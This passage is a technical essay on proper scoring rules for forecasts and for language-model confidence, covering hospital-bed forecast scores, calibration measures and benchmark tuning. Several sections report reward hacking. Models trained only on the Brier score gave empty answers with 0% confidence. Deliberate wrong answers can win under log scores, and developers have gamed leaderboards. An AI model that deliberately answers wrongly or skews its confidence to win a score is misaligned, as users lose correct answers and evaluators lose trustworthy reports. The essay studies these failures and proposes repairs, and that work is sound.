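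The *Weighted Contextual Interval Score* adds a parameter δ, the size of error at which a forecast becomes useless. The score for a median is its distance from the outcome divided by δ, capped at 1. Each prediction range gets a similar score, also capped at 1, based on its width and how far the outcome falls outside it. The final score is the average of these, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a useless one.

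The score has a cap because a hospital can add only so many beds in response to a forecast. Once an error has made it add all of them, a larger error wastes nothing more. In a test on 42 Maryland hospitals, Marshall and colleagues set δ to the number of beds each hospital could typically add or remove before the forecast date. Forecasts for 14 days ahead were less certain than forecasts for 2 days ahead, but they generally scored better because the hospitals had seven times as long to correct a mistake. The score thus measures how often, and by how much, an error stayed within the number of beds a hospital could add or remove in time.

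Marshall and colleagues say that the score is improper and that nobody should use it in a competition, where forecasters could game it. They recommend it only for retrospective evaluation. This addresses the incentive problem, but the score can still rank a false forecast above a true one.

Suppose that, on days of a certain kind, a hospital needs 10 beds 40% of the time, 40 beds 25% of the time and 70 beds 35% of the time, and that δ is 10. An accurate forecast gives a median of 40 and a 50% range from 10 to 70. The median is exactly right on 25% of the days and gets the maximum penalty of 1 on the rest, so its average penalty is 0.75. The range is wide enough to get the maximum penalty every day, which brings the forecast's overall penalty to 0.875. A forecast that puts all its probability on 10 beds is exactly right on 40% of the days and gets the maximum penalty on the others, so its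 overall penalty is only 0.60.

The problem also arises outside this artificial example with its three isolated outcomes. A true 50% range that is at least four times as wide as δ gets the maximum penalty from its width alone. Shrinking that range to a single point cannot worsen the score, and improves it whenever the outcome lands near that point. The score therefore rewards false certainty when real uncertainty is large compared with what a hospital can absorb. This may often happen when an epidemic is surging or collapsing, which is when Marshall and colleagues found that forecasts of hospital admissions were least useful.

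The false forecast would have been more useful to a manager who simply prepared the median number of beds. That manager would have had a workable plan on 40% of days with the false forecast and on 25% with the accurate one. But a manager who believed the accurate forecast, and knew that an error of 10 beds was too large to fix, would have prepared 10 beds, the best choice, and also succeeded on 40% of days. The accurate forecast scores worse only because the score is based on preparing the median, which is a poor decision here.

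Copying the median is a questionable plan for a hospital in any case, because it makes sense only if a spare bed is as bad as a missing one. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) notes that hospitals made room for COVID-19 patients by postponing elective surgery and other planned treatment, so spare beds do have a downside. But if providing a bed is a tenth as bad as lacking one that a patient needs, the hospital should prepare enough beds to meet the need with 90% probability, not 50%.

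### Scoring the decision

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a general way to tailor a score to a particular use of the forecast while keeping the score proper. The evaluator first specifies the loss from each possible action under each possible outcome, then finds the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. The forecast's score is the loss that this action would have caused given the actual outcome.

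Such a score is always proper. If outcomes follow a forecast, then by definition no action has a lower expected loss than the one chosen from that forecast, though an action chosen from a different forecast can tie with it. In the hospital example, the accurate forecast and the false one both lead to 10 beds and both score 0.60. A score with the cap can therefore still be proper, as long as the evaluator applies the cap to the best decision the forecast supports.

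Gerding and colleagues apply the method to a limited supply of a medical resource that officials must divide among regions before they know where patients will need it. A forecast's *allocation score* is the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided. Suppose the forecasts for two regions are exponential distributions with averages of 1 and 4 units, and officials have 10 units. The best division under these forecasts is 2 and 8. If the regions turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is short by 2. One unit of that shortage was unavoidable, so the score is 1.

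A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 would lead to the same division and get the same score. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it doesn't penalize errors in the overall level of need that don't affect the division. An official who also had to decide how much to buy would need a different scoring rule.

They tested the score on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States during the Omicron wave, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. For January 3, 2022, one of the ten models had the second-best weighted interval score but the third-worst allocation score. Allocation based on its forecast would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. It would have left 1,358 units of need unmet that perfect foresight would have met, compared with 669 for the best model. Averaged over 13 weeks, only a forecast that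 combined several models did better than dividing the supply by population. A proper score therefore produced the kind of finding about usefulness that Marshall and colleagues wanted.

However, Gerding and colleagues' own test was not quite proper, because they chose the score after the fact. The forecasters had submitted only 23 points from each distribution, so the evaluators had to fill in the rest, which can lead to a different division from the one the forecaster would have recommended. The discrepancies were small except in the tails, where they could be severe. If the forecasters had known the rule in advance, they could have chosen their 23 points to produce the division they thought best. Gerding and colleagues suggest announcing the decision in advance and asking forecasters for the division itself.

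### Which premise is in dispute?

Bracher assumes that an evaluation must never rank a wrong forecast above the right one. Marshall and colleagues assume that an evaluation must reflect a stated use, and for past forecasts they are willing to give up Bracher's requirement to meet their own. The allocation score meets both requirements, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between them.

Giving up the first premise can also defeat the purpose of the second. The forecaster in the earlier example thinks the peak will probably come in week 2. Suppose an official has to schedule preparations around a single week, and they work if the peak comes within one week of it. Given the honest forecast, the official would choose week 3 and succeed 92.5% of the time. The distorted forecast puts 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5, so the official would choose week 4, which seems certain to work because it is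 within one week of both. The preparations would actually succeed only 37.5% of the time. The multibin score was meant to serve people who can tolerate an error of one week, but it gives the better score to the forecast that would mislead them.

For a benchmark of language models, the counterpart of the allocation score is the restricted average that Flores and colleagues use in medicine, which covers only the thresholds that real users are likely to have. To use it, someone must name those users and their thresholds. Gerding and colleagues concede that this may be impossible for some purposes, such as keeping the public informed about an outbreak. Bracher's approach suits those cases better. He recommends grading with a general proper score and reporting a measure that is easier to interpret alongside it.

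## Does a proper score protect a benchmark from developers who tune to it?

Developers can tune a language model to the Brier score even if the model itself is not optimizing it. They usually have many versions to choose from, because they save checkpoints during training, try different instructions, and can recalibrate the stated confidences before release. If they choose partly by score, they will tend to release the version that scores best, even if nobody intends to cheat.

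Properness therefore matters whether or not the model itself is optimizing the score. If developers choose between versions of a model using an improper score, they can favor one that misstates its chance of being right. With a proper score, no set of confidences in the same answers has a better expected score than the true frequencies, so selection pushes toward the best estimate available. Whether this protects a benchmark depends on how developers tune their models and which changes each score would reward.

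### Evidence that developers select by score

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the company's published Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, this came out almost immediately after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Each score may have been a correct measurement of some model, but no single model available to users had achieved all of them.

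Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions and publishing the best. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few favored companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points on Arena's chess-like scale, enough to win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. Part of such a gain is luck, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements is usually an overestimate, even when the score is proper.

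These cases are about the quality of a model's answers. They show that companies select models by score when a leaderboard matters to them, but not that any company has yet selected a model for its Brier score or ECE. For confidence, the argument is mostly a prediction about what would happen if those scores became as prominent as accuracy is now.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

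The best-known argument about the effects of benchmark grading, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is also about answers. It is the reasoning behind the stated thresholds that Moon later tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The second will get some of its guesses right and score higher, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will keep the one that guesses.

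"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is partly an insider's account of the industry, since three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. It found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below an answer of fair quality that contains a fabrication.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why adding a test for fabrication may not help. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", a developer can fix this with a single test, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other benchmarks. But admitting uncertainty lowers its scores on almost all of them, and those losses can easily outweigh the gain on one test that rewards it.

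*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Afterwards the model declined to answer 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. It was right on 60.9% of the questions it did answer, up from 49.4%. But the share of all questions it got right fell from roughly 49% to 44%, because it declined some that it would have answered correctly. A developer selecting by accuracy over all questions would therefore reject the trained version. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the trained version would score about 16 points per hundred questions, compared with about −1 for the original.

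Training with a reward therefore changes how much a model guesses, even though announcing the reward in a prompt often has little effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the training reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

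However, we can't predict the outcome of training just by working out which behavior earns the highest reward. In *Train for Truth*, abstaining always earned the full point, so a model that maximized the reward would never have risked an answer. The trained model still answered most GPQA questions.

### Objections to the grading argument

Kalai and colleagues show that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over abstaining, and that most of the benchmarks they examined use it. They don't measure how much of models' guessing comes from developers selecting on those benchmarks, and other causes are plausible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts their argument but also attributes the guessing partly to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train models on these preferences, so models could learn to sound confident even if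 every benchmark rewarded abstention.

One of Moon's results fits this explanation. Moon measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model assigned to its chosen option, minus its accuracy. Overconfidence was 9 percentage points higher after preference training, in which models learn from comparisons between answers, than after the preceding stage. The comparison is observational, and the developers may have designed their preference training with benchmarks in mind. But it suggests that changing how benchmarks grade answers would remove only some of the pressure toward overconfidence.

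A second objection is to the remedy proposed by Kalai and colleagues, who want mainstream benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. They point out that a single model could then be best at every threshold, since it could adjust its behavior to the one in the prompt. But the open models that Moon tested barely adjusted. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model trained to read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well when penalties were high. So developers might again be tempted to use different models for different benchmarks.

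This doesn't refute the proposal, which aims to change the models that developers build in future. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain. Whether models learn to abstain when it matters depends on what developers train and select for, and Moon's results show that this is harder to learn than the threshold arithmetic suggests.

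### Distortion without intent

Right-or-wrong grading affects whether a model answers, and an improper score can do similar damage to the confidence the model states. Bracher worried that influenza forecasters might game the multibin score by accident through *cross-validation*, in which they fit a model to part of their data, score it on the rest, and keep the settings that score best. If the score is improper, this routine procedure could produce hedged forecasts without the forecasters realizing it.

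Suppose a language model is right 90% of the time on half of its answers and 60% of the time on the other half, and that it states exactly these confidences. Its developer adds a "sharpness" setting, k, which raises the odds implied by each confidence to the power k. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so k = 2 turns it into 81 to 1, or 98.8%. The developer tries several values of k and keeps the one with the best score.

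| Sharpness k | Confidence in the 90% group | Confidence in the 60% group | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 55.1% | 0.177 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.165 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 0.173 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 99.998% | 88.4% | 0.210 | 0.262 |

With absolute error, the linear score from earlier sections, every increase in k improves the score. The search will therefore choose the highest value the developer allows, and the model's confidences will approach 100% on everything. To the developer, this would look like ordinary tuning on held-out data. With the Brier score, the same search chooses k = 1, which leaves the accurate confidences unchanged.

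### Where tuning leads under each metric

A developer with more freedom could replace the confidences altogether. With the answers unchanged, we can compare the accurate confidences with two simpler policies, one that always states the model's overall accuracy of 75% and one that always states 100%.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Absolute error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.165 | 0.33 | 0 |
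| 75% throughout | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Tuning on absolute error leads the model to report 100% confidence on every answer. Of the three policies, this one has the worst Brier score and is the least helpful to anyone deciding which answers to check. Tuning on the Brier score leads to the accurate confidences. The ECE correctly penalizes 100% confidence, but it gives the accurate confidences the same score as a constant 75%, from which users can't tell which half of the answers is more reliable.

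That tie holds only for the true frequencies, and on an actual test the constant tends to get the lower ECE. Suppose a test has 100 questions from each half, and by chance the model gets 93 right in the first half instead of 90 and 56 in the second instead of 60. The accurate confidences, 90% and 60%, are then off by 3 and 4 points, for an ECE of 0.035. A constant 75% puts all 200 questions in one bin, where the two errors partly cancel. The model got 149 of them right, or 74.5%, so the constant's ECE is 0.005.

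If both groups had done better than expected, or both worse, the two policies would have had the same ECE. So the accurate confidences can never have a lower ECE than the constant, and they have a higher one about half the time. On average, their ECE would be about 0.032, compared with 0.023 for the constant. By contrast, the constant would get a better Brier score than the accurate confidences on fewer than 1% of such tests.

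*ConfidenceBench* reports both metrics, and its results show how much a developer could gain. If Claude Opus 4.6 had stated 76% confidence, its overall accuracy, on every question, its ECE would have fallen from 0.069 to about zero, well below the human volunteer's, even though its Brier score would have worsened by 0.079. A developer wouldn't know the exact accuracy in advance but could probably estimate it to within a few points from similar questions.

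### Calibration measures that don't reward hedging

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld identified this problem in 1985, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*. He argued that a calibration score is improper when applied to a limited number of forecasts. It gives forecasters an incentive to ignore some of what they know and report the frequency for a broader class of cases, which is easier to predict. In the example, the constant 75% is the frequency for all 200 answers, and the accurate confidences are the frequencies for two smaller groups.

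Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that the problem is general. Replacing every stated confidence in a set with the set's average can't make the ECE worse, whatever the outcomes were, and the same is true of several more sophisticated calibration measures. In their most extreme example, the true probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. Without binning, each of a truthful forecaster's reports forms its own group with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. Someone who always says 50% would have an ECE of about 0.013 after 1,000 forecasts.

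The Brier score avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. In the tuning example, perfectly calibrated confidences score 0.165 however many questions the test contains. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) asked whether one measure could be both *truthful* and *complete*. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities can do best, or nearly best, by reporting them. They call it complete if, among other things, the average penalty for reporting the correct probability of a repeated event shrinks toward zero as forecasts accumulate. The calibration measures they examined were complete but far from truthful, whereas proper scores are truthful but not complete.

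In their example, a forecaster predicts a repeating series of three events. The first is a coin toss, the second never happens, and the third always does. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and will appear slightly miscalibrated whenever the tosses don't split evenly. A strategic forecaster can correct this by lying. After heads, the forecaster also says 50% for the event that can't happen, and after tails, for the event that is bound to happen. Exactly half of the events given 50% then occur, so calibration is perfect. Haghtalab and colleagues make this strategy much less rewarding by computing the error on a random subset of the forecasts, so that the forecaster can't know which past errors need to be balanced. Under their measure, a truthful forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible one. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*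 (2026) continues this work and separately defines measures that limit the difference between the truthful forecaster's penalty and the lowest possible one, and measures that limit the ratio.

A benchmarked model usually gets no feedback between questions. Hartline and colleagues study a setting closer to this, in which all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. Their measure splits the forecasts into two groups at a boundary between 0 and 1. In each group, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecast probabilities and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the total number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible boundaries.

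It matters that the measure doesn't divide each group's error by the group's size. For any group, the expected squared difference is the squared gap between the sum of the reports and the sum of the true probabilities, plus the variance of the sum of the outcomes. The gap is zero for a truthful forecaster. If the outcomes are independent, the variances add up to the same total however the reports divide the outcomes into groups. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by merging groups, and no report has a better expected result than the truth.

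This removes the reward for hedging but barely rewards informative confidences. Suppose a test draws 200 questions at random from the two halves in the tuning example. On this measure, the accurate confidences have an expected error of 0.00083, and the constant 75% has 0.00094. The constant's result would typically vary by about 0.0013 from one test to the next, so it would often score better than the accurate confidences. Answering with 100% confidence throughout has an expected error of 0.063, which is clearly worse than either. A developer can therefore use this measure to check whether confidences are calibrated, but it offers little help in choosing between an informative model and an uninformative one. The Brier scores of the two calibrated policies differ by 0.0225, a gap that is usually detectable with 200 questions.

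*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events can stop being truthful for questions with more than two possible answers if evaluators apply it to a predictor's confidence in its chosen answer.

### When lowering a proper score produces calibration

So far, the developer's options have included accurate confidences. In practice, these may not be available, and a proper score can only favor the best available option. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that even the version with the best possible score in a restricted set may be badly calibrated.

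One example uses logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. The true probability is 0 for low values of some measurement, 50% for middle values and 100% for high values. A smooth S-curve can't follow these steps. The curve with the best logarithmic score is badly miscalibrated, although the method could have produced a flat line at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. The curve scores better than the flat line because it conveys a lot of information about the outcome, which outweighs its calibration error. The user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, nevertheless says that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly optimizes this score.

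Błasiok and colleagues then show when the popular belief is true. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no fixed adjustment to its stated probabilities would improve a strictly proper score. If events given an 80% probability happen 60% of the time, replacing every 80% with 60% improves the score. If no such replacement helps, every stated probability already matches its frequency. They also prove an approximate version for the Brier score, limited to adjustments that vary smoothly with the stated probability. If the best of these would improve the score by at most 0.0001, a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most the square root of that, or 0.01.

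Recalibration is therefore a particularly safe way for developers to tune under a proper score, provided they have enough data. Suppose the model in the tuning example had originally assigned 95% to its stronger half and 80% to its weaker half. Its Brier score would have been 0.186. The best fixed adjustment changes these probabilities to 90% and 60%, which lowers the score to 0.165.

But if the model had stated 100% for everything, the best adjustment would change every 100% to 75%, giving a score of 0.1875. To do better, the developer would have to find or train a version that can tell the two halves apart.

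The condition must hold for new questions as well as those used for tuning. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated, despite being trained on a proper score, because the condition failed on new images. The classifiers fit small training sets almost perfectly, so their training scores were a poor guide to their performance on new images. A developer who tunes confidence on a few hundred benchmark questions could overfit in the same way.

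### Training directly on the Brier score

Selecting among versions of a model lowers a score slowly, because a developer has to produce each version before comparing it with the others. Training can lower the score directly. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models on a form of the Brier score that they say "correctly incentivizes the model to report its true probability of being correct". The word "incentivizes" is almost literal here, because training pushes the model toward whatever report scores best.

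To use the Brier score in this way, Li and colleagues had to deal with the fact that a language model doesn't compute a single confidence. Before it writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100 that it might write. Their loss is the average Brier score over those possibilities. If an answer has a probability q of being right, and the model has a probability wᵢ of stating the confidence pᵢ, the expected loss is

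q(1 − q) + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q)².

Training can change the first term only by changing the answer. The second term is smallest when the model always states the available number closest to q. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that writes 60 or 80 with equal probability has an expected loss of 0.22, while a model that always writes 70 has an expected loss of 0.21. The training data only have to record whether each answer was right, not a "correct" confidence for it.

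Li and colleagues trained the models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that typically require several steps of reasoning. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four other benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
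| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

The ECE fell in all fifteen cases, though in one it barely changed. Since a constant confidence can also produce a low ECE, these numbers alone don't show that the models learned to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. But Li and colleagues also measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and report gains of up to 14.4% over the best competing method. A constant confidence can't improve this measure. Models trained on numbers also gave more informative ratings than the competing methods did when the prompt asked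 for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead.

Qwen's result on HotpotQA shows that training with a proper loss can still leave a model badly calibrated. Even after training on this kind of question, its ECE was 0.42. A fixed adjustment to its confidences could therefore improve its Brier score by about 0.18 (the square of 0.42) or more. By Błasiok and colleagues' criterion, training had stopped far from the point where a proper score guarantees calibration. Simpler methods also sometimes did better than ConfTuner. On StrategyQA, averaging Qwen's confidence over three attempts, with no training, gave an ECE of 0.123, compared with 0.182 for ConfTuner.

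Calibration improved much less on new tasks than on HotpotQA. Training reduced Llama's ECE by 92% on HotpotQA and by an average of 45% on the other four benchmarks. The reductions were 85% and 45% for Ministral, and 33% and 19% for Qwen. If a benchmark consisted only of questions like HotpotQA's, the trained Llama model would look almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04. But users who asked it questions like TruthfulQA's, which often mislead people, would get confidences that were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

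## What can a developer still gain under a proper score?

If a model states confidence p in an answer whose true chance of being right is q, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Properness concerns only the second term. Once the answer is fixed, no stated confidence scores better than q. But developers also influence which answers a model gives and whether it answers at all, and they decide which version to submit and how closely to fit it to the test.

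### Answering wrongly on purpose

The first term, q(1 − q), is zero when an answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence therefore gets a perfect Brier score of 0. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected score of 0.24. The logarithmic score also rewards the deliberate error, which scores 0, while the honest answer has an expected score of 0.67.

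A benchmarked model forecasts whether its own answer is right. Because it also chooses the answer, it can improve its score by giving one it expects to be wrong and stating low confidence. Weather forecasters can't do this, because they don't choose whether it rains. On an open-ended question, the model can give any nonsense answer. On a multiple-choice question, it needs to know a little about which options are unlikely. If it gives option A a 60% chance and the other three options 13.3% each, choosing B and stating 13.3% has an expected Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for choosing A and stating 60% (lower is better). Chan (2022) proves a related result in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, which is that strictly proper rules don't deter forecasters from manipulating the events they can influence to get a better score.

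No company would want to sell a model that gets everything wrong, and the failure would show up in the accuracy that benchmarks publish next to the Brier score. Selective errors are harder to spot. A model that deliberately fails 5% of the questions, each of which it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, loses 3 percentage points of accuracy and improves its Brier score by 0.012. Still, the greater danger is probably that training will produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

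Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They started with a model that answered 63% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, the set of multi-step questions also used to train ConfTuner. They trained it further with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was the negative Brier score. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

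### Paying for correct answers

Damani and colleagues repair the reward by adding a point for a correct answer. The total is 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. With a calibrated confidence p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This expected reward rises with p, so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right now has an expected reward of 0.36, and a deliberate error still gets 0. The same fix doesn't work with the logarithmic score.

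| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic version, a deliberate error beats any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The theorem has two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. Among answers given with calibrated confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. The proof of the second part depends on how much the reward for correctness must offset, because at low confidence a right answer receives a larger penalty than a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 10%, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.01 for a wrong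 one. The reward for correctness has to cover this difference at every confidence level p. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so one point is exactly enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough.

The repair worked well in practice. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table also gives averages for six other question sets not used in training.

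| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, Brier | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below 0.37.

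The evidence on the logarithmic version is mixed. In a toy task, Damani and colleagues showed the model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Accuracy fell to zero when the model was trained with the logarithmic version and reached 34% with the Brier version. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic version answered 59.5% of questions correctly and showed no sign of deliberate errors.

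Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find them on realistic questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two source passages at random. The table shows its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
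| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the expected reward to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. Deliberate errors then increase the expected reward on questions the model is likely to miss, and accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard ones. The same reward drove accuracy to practically zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did almost no damage on an easier set. Tan and colleagues made the logarithmic score safe by dividing it by ln 202, about 5.3. The one point for correctness then outweighs any advantage the score gives a wrong answer over a right one at the same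 confidence, provided that confidence is above 1/203. They also recommend clipping confidences to that range.

These conditions concern what maximizes the reward, and training doesn't always reach that maximum. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards satisfied every condition in their theory, yet training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues' method improved calibration on programming tasks but lost some accuracy.

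Benchmark designers can close this first gap in the scoring rule by ranking models on accuracy minus the Brier score. On *ConfidenceBench*, that would break the tie at the top, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.724 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.657. But the ranking would then depend heavily on a model's knowledge, while *ConfidenceBench* was supposed to isolate how well a model's confidence reflects the limits of that knowledge. The weights also matter, because combining the two published numbers but counting the Brier score double would reopen the gap.

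*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a more cautious version of the repair. Its rule scores a forecaster on the value of the action taken and adds a proper score too small to change which action is best. If the best answer to every question were at least 5 percentage points more likely to be right than the next best, adding a Brier score with a weight below 0.05 could never give a worse answer a higher expected score. Damani and colleagues can use the full weight because they need only the bound on 1 − 2p, not an assumption about the gap between answers.

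The alternative is to give the model answers that are already written and ask only how likely each is to be correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) does this with one question set, HaluEval, in which about half the answers are false. A developer can't raise the score on such a test by having the model answer wrongly on purpose. But the test measures how well a model judges other people's answers, which may differ from how well it judges its own.

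### Fitting confidence to a hard test

Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every answer, and 80% of its answers to users' questions are right. On a hard benchmark it gets only 30% right, and its Brier score is 0.46. The developer lowers every confidence to 30%, and the benchmark score falls to 0.21. Users then see 30% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time. The excess score on users' questions rises from zero to 0.5² = 0.25, the same amount the developer gained on the benchmark.

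No scoring rule can prevent this, because 30% was the right number for the test's questions. Every strictly proper rule would have given the same change a better score.

Such a change also needs little data. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated confidences computed from the probabilities a model assigns to its own text, and one standard method often worked with as few as 50 examples. An adjustment fitted to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K also helped on a harder version of the set, but one fitted to the harder version generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. A developer who tuned to a hard benchmark and sold to people with ordinary questions would likewise be applying an adjustment fitted on harder questions to easier ones.

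Damani and colleagues' full results show how much a test's difficulty can accidentally make a model look better than it is. The table compares three sources of confidence on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and CommonsenseQA, which was easy for the models. The classifier is a second model they trained on the Brier score to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Source of confidence | Brier score on SimpleQA (about 12% right) | Brier score on CommonsenseQA (about 91% right) |
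|---|---|---|
| Model trained on correctness only | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Separate classifier | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Model trained on correctness minus Brier | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Always stating the accuracy on that set | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The model trained on correctness alone stated between 85% and 100% confidence on nearly every question. It scored very badly on SimpleQA, but on CommonsenseQA its confidence happened to match its accuracy, and it scored better than the model trained to be calibrated. The classifier, whose confidence was low, did well on SimpleQA and badly on CommonsenseQA. A benchmark using either set alone would have ranked one of these two first, although neither did better than a constant confidence would have.

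Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven commercial and open models. Across all their question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on the hard sets and mostly underconfident on the easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*. A uniform cut in confidence would therefore correct the overconfidence on the hard sets but worsen the underconfidence on the easy ones.

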